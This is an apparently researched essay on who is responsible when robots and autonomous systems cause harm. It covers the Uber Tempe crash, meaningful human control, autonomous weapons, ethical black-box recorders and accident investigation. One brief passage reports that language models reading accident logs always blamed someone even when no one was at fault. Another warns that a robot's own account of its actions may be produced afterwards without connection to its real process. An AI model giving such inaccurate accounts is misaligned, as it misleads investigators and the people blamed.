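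With machine learning, designers can supply examples instead of writing down exactly what they want, but they then have to show that the learned program does what they want. The program's answers are probabilities. Burton and colleagues describe a program that might put the chance that an object is a pedestrian at 83%. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give only a 26% chance of a person and a 67% chance of a road sign.

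If the designers couldn't fully express their intentions, the car may behave in a way that nobody intended or could have foreseen, which creates the responsibility gap. The paper's remedy is reflective equilibrium, a procedure from the philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. A team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting would discuss borderline cases, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They would compare their answers with their principles and with what is technically possible, then revise whichever seems wrong.

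If the car later speeds up to avoid an obstacle and hits somebody, the manufacturer can no longer say that nobody had considered the case. The procedure makes it fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it gives the manufacturer more control. Burton and colleagues concede that the procedure doesn't deal with changes made after the design stage. Ideally, they would have a regulator oversee it, which would be a big change for most regulators.

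The liability gap arises when an injured person has to bear the financial loss because no maker, operator or user is liable for it. In English law, if a hospital porter carelessly runs a trolley into a visitor, the visitor can claim from the porter and usually from the hospital too, since employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. If a robot pushes the trolley, there may be no negligent employee for the hospital to be liable for, even though the injury is the same. The visitor may have a separate claim against the robot's maker under product liability law. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", meaning that a victim should be no worse off because a machine did the job. Without it, an employer could reduce its legal exposure by replacing staff with machines.

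### The Uber crash in Tempe

Many robots have a human supervisor, who may be blamed after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, blaming the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

The best-known test of the idea is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, while one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

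The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second in case of a false alarm. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

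Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The investigators also criticised Uber, which had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with its failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching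 a machine that usually works. It also listed Arizona's limited oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges; no engineer or manager did. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

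Vasquez's case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had several seconds in which she could probably have prevented the death. She had much more control than a remote operator whose video arrives half a second before a collision. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and disabled the automatic braking that might have made up for her mistake. She may deserve some blame and still have received too much of it.

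The crash also does not fit Matthias's argument very well. Nobody chose Herzberg's death, but people at Uber chose the one-second delay, the single operator and the disabled brakes, and a careful person could have foreseen that each was dangerous. Responsibility was hard to assign because many people had made these decisions at different times, while only one person was in the driving seat when the car hit her.

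### Meaningful human control

Putting a person in the driving seat doesn't guarantee control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

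A machine can meet both conditions while it works by itself, and putting a person at the controls doesn't ensure that it meets either one. The Uber car failed the tracking condition because its software didn't respond in time to a woman crossing the road, which is an obvious reason to slow down.

#### Surgical robots

Surgery offers clear examples of machines that people can control without moving them themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe ROBODOC, which mills bone according to a plan prepared before the operation, while a surgeon watches and can intervene. Bone is rigid, so the team can measure it accurately and predict what the robot will do. ROBODOC can meet the tracking condition because its cuts follow the surgeon's plan. It can also meet the tracing condition if the supervising surgeon understands the plan and the robot's limits.

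Soft tissue makes both conditions harder to meet. The experimental Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has stitched pig intestine and did better than expert surgeons on several measures of stitch quality. But intestine moves with breathing and blood flow, so the robot has to keep adapting, and the supervising surgeon must repeatedly judge whether its latest adjustment still makes sense. To a limited extent, STAR can also generate its own plan for the stitches. The surgeon's approval of such a plan is a real check only if she can understand why the robot proposes it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time.

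Explainability therefore matters before anything goes wrong. A surgeon who doesn't know why the robot recommends one plan over another can't tell when to refuse it, and training can only partly correct the tendency to trust the machine over her own judgement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also suggest a sensible way to assign responsibility after a robot does harm. A surgeon might be responsible if she neglected her duties of control and could have prevented the harm by fulfilling them. If she can show that she fulfilled them, investigators may then consider whether other people are responsible. This rule protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, provided that a human can perform those duties.

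#### Weapons

For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top, a human selects the target and starts the attack. One step down, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. Further down, the program chooses the target and a human approves the choice, or can only call off the attack. At the bottom, the program selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini want one of the top two arrangements as the default, with internationally agreed exceptions. Their tests of meaningful control differ slightly from tracking and tracing. They require that the human act as a fail-safe, that someone be accountable, and that a moral agent take the decisions that affect people's rights.

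One exception they would consider is a defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles. Tracking is fairly easy because a ship's crew wants every incoming missile stopped, and few other things look like a missile. The officer who turns the system on knows what it will fire at, so tracing works too.

The case is different for a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters over several hours. The law forbids attacks on civilians, wounded soldiers who are out of action and anyone surrendering. Recognising these people can depend on a gesture or what happened a minute earlier. Image recognition can also fail in ways that no human would expect. In one experiment that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, an AI system classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle after researchers made changes to it that were invisible to the naked eye. The drone therefore may not respond to the reasons that ought to stop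 an attack. Its commander also fails the tracing condition if she can't know whom it is likely to kill.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a machine doesn't fear for its life, so engineers could program it to hold its fire for longer than a frightened soldier would, and it might aim more accurately. If it killed fewer civilians, Sparrow's premise 5, that someone must be able to answer for every death, would seem to put having someone to blame ahead of saving lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this argument considers only the battlefield. Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, spread to terrorists and interact with each other unpredictably. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts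 have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about promises of precision, but those conflicts don't show what effect autonomy has on its own. If good evidence showed that a weapon spared civilians, premise 5 would be hard to defend as an absolute rule.

### Must a user be able to explain a weapon's effects?

Some campaigners want explanation to be a legal condition for using a weapon. Article 36, a British organisation that helped make "meaningful human control" a central term in the debate, sets out the idea in *'Explicability as a way to secure accountability*'. Explicability means that people can understand and explain how a system works. A legal requirement for it would rule out some kinds of system, give states a standard for reviewing new weapons, and help courts judge how someone had used a permitted one.

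The Red Cross proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on location, timing, duration and type of target. Like explicability, these limits help a commander foresee what a weapon will do, but they are simpler. Even if she does not understand the weapon's neural network, she can foresee much more about an attack when it is limited to ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea.

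Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which would prohibit an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Under the draft, commanders and operators should understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and states must have effective ways to investigate incidents. It also contains the principle that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. The coalition is right that the principle isn't enough by itself, because ruling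 out the machine doesn't make it fair to blame any of the people involved.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The agreed elements still require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, according to the group's chair, who spoke at a preparatory meeting that month (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

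The two accounts are compatible, because anticipating an effect is different from explaining a decision. A commander who knows that a weapon will attack any armoured vehicle within two kilometres is better able to decide whether to launch it. If it then destroys a school bus, investigators need to know why it classified the bus as armoured. Explainability and traceability are supposed to provide that information, and without them it will be harder to tell a defect from a reckless order.

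States also disagree about what human control requires. Russia told the preparatory meeting that control matters, but that each state should choose its form and no new restrictions are necessary. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the agreed wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Tracking and tracing don't require constant direct control either. But if each state may decide what counts as control, the requirement could exclude very little.

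On 21 November 2026, members of the UN arms convention agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this followed more than ten years of discussion, and that the United States favoured non-binding norms. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so American and Russian opposition prevented negotiations on a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Experts will write a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

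### Could the robot itself be responsible?

The remaining option is to reject premise 3 and hold the robot responsible for the harm. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a special legal status for robots. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

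The proposal to give robots legal personality had a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons. A company can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, although it has no mind or body. If a robot had legal personality and some money of its own, an injured pedestrian could sue it without having to find out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the fleet operator was at fault. The proposal was about compensation and did not require anyone to believe that a robot could feel guilty.

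In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected each legal model for it. A robot with the status of a natural person would seem to acquire human rights such as dignity. Treating a robot like a company wouldn't work either, because a company has humans who represent and direct it.

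Asaro had already doubted that making robots legal persons would solve the problem. It isn't clear what the person would be, since thousands of robots can run copies of one program. A court would have to decide whether it was judging one machine or all of them. It is just as unclear how anyone could punish the program.

The most serious objection to making a robot a legal person is that it earns nothing for itself, so somebody else has to fund any compensation. If the fund held €10,000 and the victim's injuries cost €1 million, the robot's legal personality could protect the company that built it from paying the rest. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. Compulsory insurance avoids this danger because it gives the victim someone to claim from without making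 the robot a person. Parliament changed course in 2020, when its liability proposals started from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

A British group had reached a similar position in 2010. The country's research councils for engineering and the humanities brought together experts who drew up five Principles of Robotics. According to the second, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Under the fifth, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group suggested a public register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence naming the robot's maker and the person who acquired it.

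The principles aren't law, but the fifth would help a pedestrian who is knocked down by a robot and doesn't know whom to contact. Its value depends on whose name is in the register. If the name is that of a student who watches ten delivery robots on a screen, the register would formally make the student a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame despite having little control. It is fairer to demand an answer from a company that can change the software, slow the robots down or take them off the street, because it has much more control.

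## What should a robot record, and how is a robot accident investigated?

A company can properly account for an accident only if someone can find out what its robot did, and the best evidence is often inside the machine. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and information about the robot's internal state. According to the Responsible Technology Institute in Oxford, they called it "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield called for a law requiring a standard recorder in every robot and in some other AI systems.

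### Aircraft and car recorders

In the late 1940s, the Royal Air Force informally called navigational instruments "black boxes", and the term then spread to any sealed apparatus. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. The early ones stored little more than navigation data and how the pilots moved the controls, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the autopilot settings and the condition of components. A separate cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' conversation.

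Many cars have an event data recorder, which is simpler than an aircraft's flight recorder. The IEEE published a standard for event data recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

A 30-second record is enough to investigate many collisions. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the car's system first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But that record would be of little use if a care robot ignored someone on the floor for an hour. A robot's recorder also has to store the decisions that a pilot or driver would otherwise make and could explain afterwards.

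### The 2022 draft standard

The 2022 paper contains draft 0.1 of an open standard, which anyone may read and use for free. The standard covers social robots and describes the recorder as a software module that runs alongside the robot's controller or on a separate computer. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder shouldn't affect how the robot moves.

The recorder holds a single "meta data" record that identifies the robot. It must include the robot's name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person; the operator and serial number are optional. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest.

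The remaining space is for "robot data" records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. When the space runs out, each new record overwrites the oldest one. Labelled fields can hold touch, infrared and temperature readings, camera images, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, and the robot's replies. Each motor has one field for the position the controller commanded and another for the position the motor reached. If the controller commanded a wheel to stop and the wheel kept turning, investigators would look for a mechanical fault before blaming the software. A decision field combines a four-digit code with a reason in words.

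The draft includes this sample record for a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | Robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | Number of fields and characters (the sample leaves the character count open) |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | How full the battery is |
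| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the wheel on the left |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the wheel on the right |
| irSe | 0.05 for sensors 1 to 5 and 8 | Infrared readings |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum for the record |

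Sensors 6 and 7 gave higher readings than the rest, and the robot turned left to avoid something on its right. An investigator could match the decision to the readings behind it, but not find out what the obstacle was. She also couldn't check whether the wheels turned as ordered, because the sample leaves out the demanded wheel positions.

### Weaknesses in the draft

In the draft, every field for a sensor, motor or decision is optional. This is reasonable for sensors, because many robots have no gyroscope or microphone, but that reason doesn't apply to decisions, which every autonomous robot makes. A record containing little more than the time and a checksum would comply. A manufacturer that logs decisions may leave the reason for them blank. It also chooses what each code means, so investigators need its list of codes to interpret the log.

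The suggested recording intervals are also long. By default, the recorder might store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and a camera image every ten. A robot moving at walking pace covers almost three metres in two seconds. In the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, a recorder with these settings would have stored two or three sets of readings and perhaps no image. The project did plan a separate standard for vehicles, but storage space is a poor reason for such long intervals even indoors. An image in the draft's example takes up 307,200 bytes, so ten images a second for an hour would need about 11 gigabytes, or 22 in the hexadecimal form the draft prescribes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card.

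The checksum is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a record. If a storage fault changes the record, the code no longer matches. However, the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which offers almost no protection against fraud because anyone who edits a record can easily calculate a new code to match.

The draft also has some plain mistakes. It requires a 64-bit checksum but allows only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. The sample record omits the time on the robot's own clock, although that field is compulsory. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, described the draft as incomplete and asked for comments, so these mistakes are forgivable. The optional decision field is a more serious problem because it makes the recorder less useful for its main purpose.

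Winfield and his co-authors also want the recorder to help a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?" This creates another problem, because the robot would have to read the recorder to answer from its log. They concede in a footnote that this breaks the one-way rule. The robot could instead keep a second copy of the log for its explanations and leave the investigators' copy alone.

### Investigation without blame

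Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In aviation, they may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. A mechanic is more likely to admit that she missed a loose bolt if she can't lose her job for it. Winfield and colleagues based their framework for robot accidents on this approach.

Most investigations are much smaller than a public inquiry into a plane crash. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands a year, and each often takes days or weeks. Staff in England's National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death.

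Investigators usually assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail. In the "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes may be in an alarm, a training course or a management decision, so investigators have to examine the organisation as well as the machine.

Winfield and Jirotka also want the recorder to help establish who is accountable, which is hard to reconcile with investigating accidents only to learn from them. An injured person may lose her best evidence if courts can't use the log, but a manufacturer has a reason to record as little as possible if they can. One reasonable compromise would be to protect what people tell safety investigators but let courts see the machine's data, since sensor readings don't depend on whether anyone fears being sued. This would work only if a rule set the minimum a robot must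 record.

### Why-because analysis

Winfield and colleagues work out causes using why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems involving people and machines. Investigators gather evidence and agree on the facts, including things that should have happened but didn't. They put the accident at the top of a diagram and work downwards, linking each event to the events that caused it.

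Investigators use a counterfactual test to check each causal link. They ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If a robot's brakes fail and it hits a chair, and working brakes would have stopped it in time, the brake failure is a cause of the collision. The robot's colour is not a cause, because the collision would have happened whatever colour it was.

The test is less reliable when an accident has two causes and either would have been enough to produce it. If the brakes failed and the software also never ordered a stop, repairing only one of them would not have prevented the accident. Testing each fault separately would therefore rule out both as causes, so investigators also need to test combinations of faults.

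### Rose's fall

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the method on their fictional case of the care robot that failed to call for help. Rose, the elderly woman, remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that, and she can't say where the robot was. A paramedic saw it moving between the living area and the kitchen for no obvious purpose. Rose was too weak to call out to the robot from more than two metres away, and she had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet. Her doctor says she had been getting more forgetful. Michelle, the cleaner, says she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week because the retirement complex requires it.

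The recorder holds data from the last 24 hours. It shows that the robot's connection to the flat's "home hub" kept dropping, including around the time of the fall. The camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data, and there is no record of the fall itself. The robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

The investigators draw separate diagrams for two accidents. The first traces the fall to Rose's attempt to reach the cupboard. The second traces the missing alarm to the failure of four ways in which the robot might have learned that she needed help:

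| How the robot could have found out | Why it failed | Would fixing this alone have raised the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing Rose call | It was too far away, probably because it didn't know where she was | No, the connection was still down |
| Detecting the fall with its own sensors | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | No, the connection was still down |
| A signal from the bracelet | Rose wasn't wearing it | No, the bracelet also relied on the hub |
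| Data from sensors around the flat | The hub connection had failed | Perhaps, if those sensors were enough to detect the fall |

The last column shows the result of the counterfactual test for each failure. Rose forgot the bracelet, but wearing it would not have brought help, because the designers had made every alarm depend on the same connection.

The investigators therefore first recommend a backup link through the mobile phone network. They also want the robot to report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose, and they want the hub to be able to make emergency calls by itself. Their remaining recommendations are to use more sensitive microphones, add a daily reminder about the bracelet, and stop using disinfectant on the robot.

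The case shows how to use the method but can't show that it works, because the same people invented the accident and the evidence. Some of the conclusions are also stronger than the evidence supports. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, although Rose can't remember where the robot was and its navigation sensors were faulty. An earlier version of the story, in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), included bruises on her legs that fitted a collision with the robot. With that detail, the investigators would have needed much better location data to clear the robot.

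### The staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, tested the recorder and the investigation process by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers. Under the original plan, which Winkle and colleagues set out, an actor would play Rose, and the neighbour and paramedic would arrive without knowing what had happened. Investigators from outside the project would then have one day to work out the cause.

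The pilot took place in April 2022 with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts. All were men, so the character Rose became Ross. Winfield reports that the two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from its log and from witnesses who were "not always reliable". The project's own news page (RoboTIPS, 2025) reports the same result for a full trial in July 2022 with different investigators.

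In June 2023 the project staged an inquiry about a girl who had become unhealthily attached to a toy robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour and added to her distress. For ethical reasons, the team simulated the investigation but not the harm to the child. The investigators found the cause by combining the robot's log with interviews. Nobody reports whether they considered that the virus might also have changed the log.

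#### The exoskeleton trial

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a trial. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to help with lifting. The recorder logged 12 values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow and signals from sensors on the wearer's arm muscles.

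In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike claims Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone. The exoskeleton loses power, a box falls on his face, and he is later found unconscious. The manager suspects Paul was too upset to control the device properly.

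Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand. The two investigators arrived after the enactment, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which supported Paul, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from storing muscle data. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence of a power failure.

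A row of zeros in the log does not prove a power failure, because the recorder itself may have failed. For this reason, the same paper later recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot is on and working. In the scenario, Paul says that the device stopped him from moving his hands, and the paramedic finds it too stiff to move. This testimony makes a power failure much more likely than a broken recorder, so the investigators needed both the witnesses and the log.

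The investigators later wished they had read the log before the interviews, so that they could have asked more specific questions. But they also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened. They found the muscle data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton specialist to help them. Their recommendations included a design that doesn't lock under load when the power fails, an alarm for faulty muscle sensors, and a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers.

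The trials are useful rehearsals but weak evidence of how much a recorder improves an investigation. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, so there is nothing to compare the results with. Carl Macrae, the lead investigator in 2024, had co-written the 2020 plan, which was supposed to keep project researchers off the investigation team. An exoskeleton is also a poor substitute for an autonomous robot, because its wearer starts most of the movements.

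### When a neural network chose the movement

A code such as 0020 can identify a written rule, but a vision-language-action model may have no rule to log. Investigators can still narrow down the cause if the recorder kept the images, the instructions and the motor commands. A blurred image suggests a camera fault. If the image clearly shows a person and the model's commands still moved the robot forward, the fault is probably in the model.

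Investigators can also rerun the robot's model on altered data. If a robot drove into a glass door, for example, an engineer could edit a reflection out of the recorded images, feed them back into the same model and see whether it now orders a stop. This applies the counterfactual test from why-because analysis to a neural network. The test can show that the reflection made a difference, but not how the network got from the reflection to the order to move.

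The experiment needs the exact version of the model and every image it received. The 2022 draft requires neither, and one image every ten seconds is far too few. Exact repetition is difficult even with complete data. Du and Chen (2026) note in *Audita* that processing several requests at once can slightly change how a computer rounds numbers, so the model may not give the same answer twice.

Another approach is to record what the robot took to be true. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a log that lists objects and the relations between them, such as a bottle standing on a counter. Each entry can include a level of confidence and a link to the observation behind it. If a robot poured water beside a cup, investigators could check whether it had recorded the cup in the wrong place and which camera reading caused the error. Li tested the system on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid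 robot and reconstructed the final state exactly every time. But the system doesn't explain why a neural network chose an action, and a model that goes straight from images to movements may never produce a list of objects to store.

### Protecting the log from changes

Li's log also addresses the weak checksum. Each record contains a cryptographic code calculated from its own contents and the code of the previous record:

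h<sub>i</sub> = SHA256(C(v<sub>i</sub>, i, h<sub>i−1</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>))

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the new information, i is the record's number, v<sub>i</sub> is the format version, and h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous record's code. C arranges these in a standard form, and SHA256, a widely used function, turns the result into a short code. If someone edits record 50, its code changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 51.

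In Li's test, the software detected all 412 corruptions she introduced, and the codes made the log only 1.72% larger than a plain one. Speed is a bigger problem than size, because the prototype checks the whole chain before it adds each record. Writing 500 records one by one took about 52 seconds, which Li acknowledges is too slow for a robot that produces data quickly.

The log is tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. Someone who controls the whole log can replace it with a new chain that looks perfect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which deals with software agents, points out that trusting a log's operator no longer works when the operator is a party to the dispute. The same problem would arise with a robot company facing a lawsuit.

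A simple defence is to give the log's latest code to someone else at regular intervals. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a system that signs the code or stores it with a separate trusted service. A high-risk robot might do this after every important action, and a simulator only at the end of each mission. If the company later replaced the log, its codes would not match those stored elsewhere. The company could still delete anything recorded since the last code was sent, and no code can show that a sensor was accurate.

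### Calculating who was responsible

Du and Chen try to calculate responsibility from the log as well as protect it. Their system, Audita, is for fleets in which several programs send commands to robots. The sender signs each command with a private key and lists the earlier messages that led to it. After an accident, Audita discards commands that had no effect on the outcome and looks for the smallest set of commands whose removal would have prevented the accident.

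Each command in that set receives a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of commands to remove, and W is the set of other facts that must be held fixed for the removal to change the outcome. Suppose two programs both command a cart to enter an aisle where somebody is working, and either command alone would have caused the accident. Removing only one command would not prevent the accident, so neither program counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Removing both would prevent it, so X has two members, W has none, and each program scores 1/2. These scores measure degrees of involvement and don't have to add up to one.

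Audita then checks whether each program or person broke a duty set out in advance. A planner that fulfilled all its duties can be involved in an accident without being culpable. Audita can also find someone at fault for failing to act, such as a supervisor who should have ordered the robots to stop.

Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated accidents with patterns based on 42 public records of robot accidents. It recovered the correct responsibility scores in every pattern. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, while language models that read the logs always named someone. Forged entries didn't change its results, but with an unsigned version of the log, the same forgeries led it to assign blame to an innocent party in all 450 tests.

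The tests show only that Audita applies its theory of causation properly, because the correct answers come from the same theory. They don't show that a court should accept that theory. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the party found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties strongly influences who is blamed.

The system also tracks only influences that pass through the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, the system could no longer detect some of the responsibility. In Rose's flat, the disinfectant on the sensors would never appear as a message, so an investigator would still have to talk to Michelle.

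### Privacy and control of the log

A care robot's recorder may hold images of someone undressing or the sound of a family argument. The 2022 draft has fields for images and sound but no rules about who may see or hear them. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive parts of a log, giving people access according to their role and keeping only what an investigation needs. Yang, Liu and colleagues think that the principle of collecting as little data as possible applies to robot logs much as it does to other AI (*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

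Overwriting the oldest records helps protect privacy, but it destroys evidence of harm that develops slowly. A 24-hour log couldn't show how Rose's sensors deteriorated over weeks of cleaning, or how a child gradually became attached to a toy. Saving data only when the robot detects an accident would protect privacy better, but it would save nothing in a case like Rose's, where the robot never detected the accident.

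The draft also does not settle who owns the log. In practice, the manufacturer often controls access, and investigators of automated-car crashes have needed its help to read the data. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues note in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that Apple refused to unlock a killer's iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and that Amazon resisted a police request for recordings from an Echo speaker in a murder case. Both companies said they were protecting their customers. A robot maker could use the same argument to protect itself, so an injured person should be able to get the data without the maker's consent.

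### Robots as witnesses

A robot can't legally testify because it isn't a person, but a court might accept its spoken or written account as another way of presenting its stored data. Salvini and colleagues worry that judges will trust the account too much. People tend to overrate information from machines, and British courts normally presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. Challenging the account may require an expert whom a poorer defendant can't afford. The robot may also have produced its explanation afterwards, without any reliable connection to the process that caused the movement. Salvini and colleagues therefore want investigators always to be able to extract the raw data.

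Webb, Jirotka and colleagues similarly argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that nobody should treat a robot's own account as neutral. They think the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation that also hears from witnesses and experts.

Human witnesses can mislead investigators too. People often describe a robot as shy or as wanting something, which could make it harder to establish what it physically did. One investigator compared this with aviation, where it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the flight control system "a bit aggressive". A witness might not even be sure that a very lifelike android was a robot.

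### Who would investigate?

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues could find no body that specialised in accidents with social robots, although the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated five accidents involving automated vehicles. In England, a care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission or the Health and Safety Executive, but Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the necessary expertise. They wanted such regulators to set up robot accident branches and also collect reports of near misses.

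The proposed investigation team has an independent leader and independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them. It also includes a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. These two would know the building and the machine best, but each might have a reason to steer the inquiry away from their employer. It would be safer to question them as witnesses and leave the conclusions to the independent members.

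Where no authority is responsible for investigating the accident, the family can only contact the manufacturer. Winfield and colleagues hope that a responsible manufacturer would bring in outside experts and share its findings with competitors, as aviation companies do.

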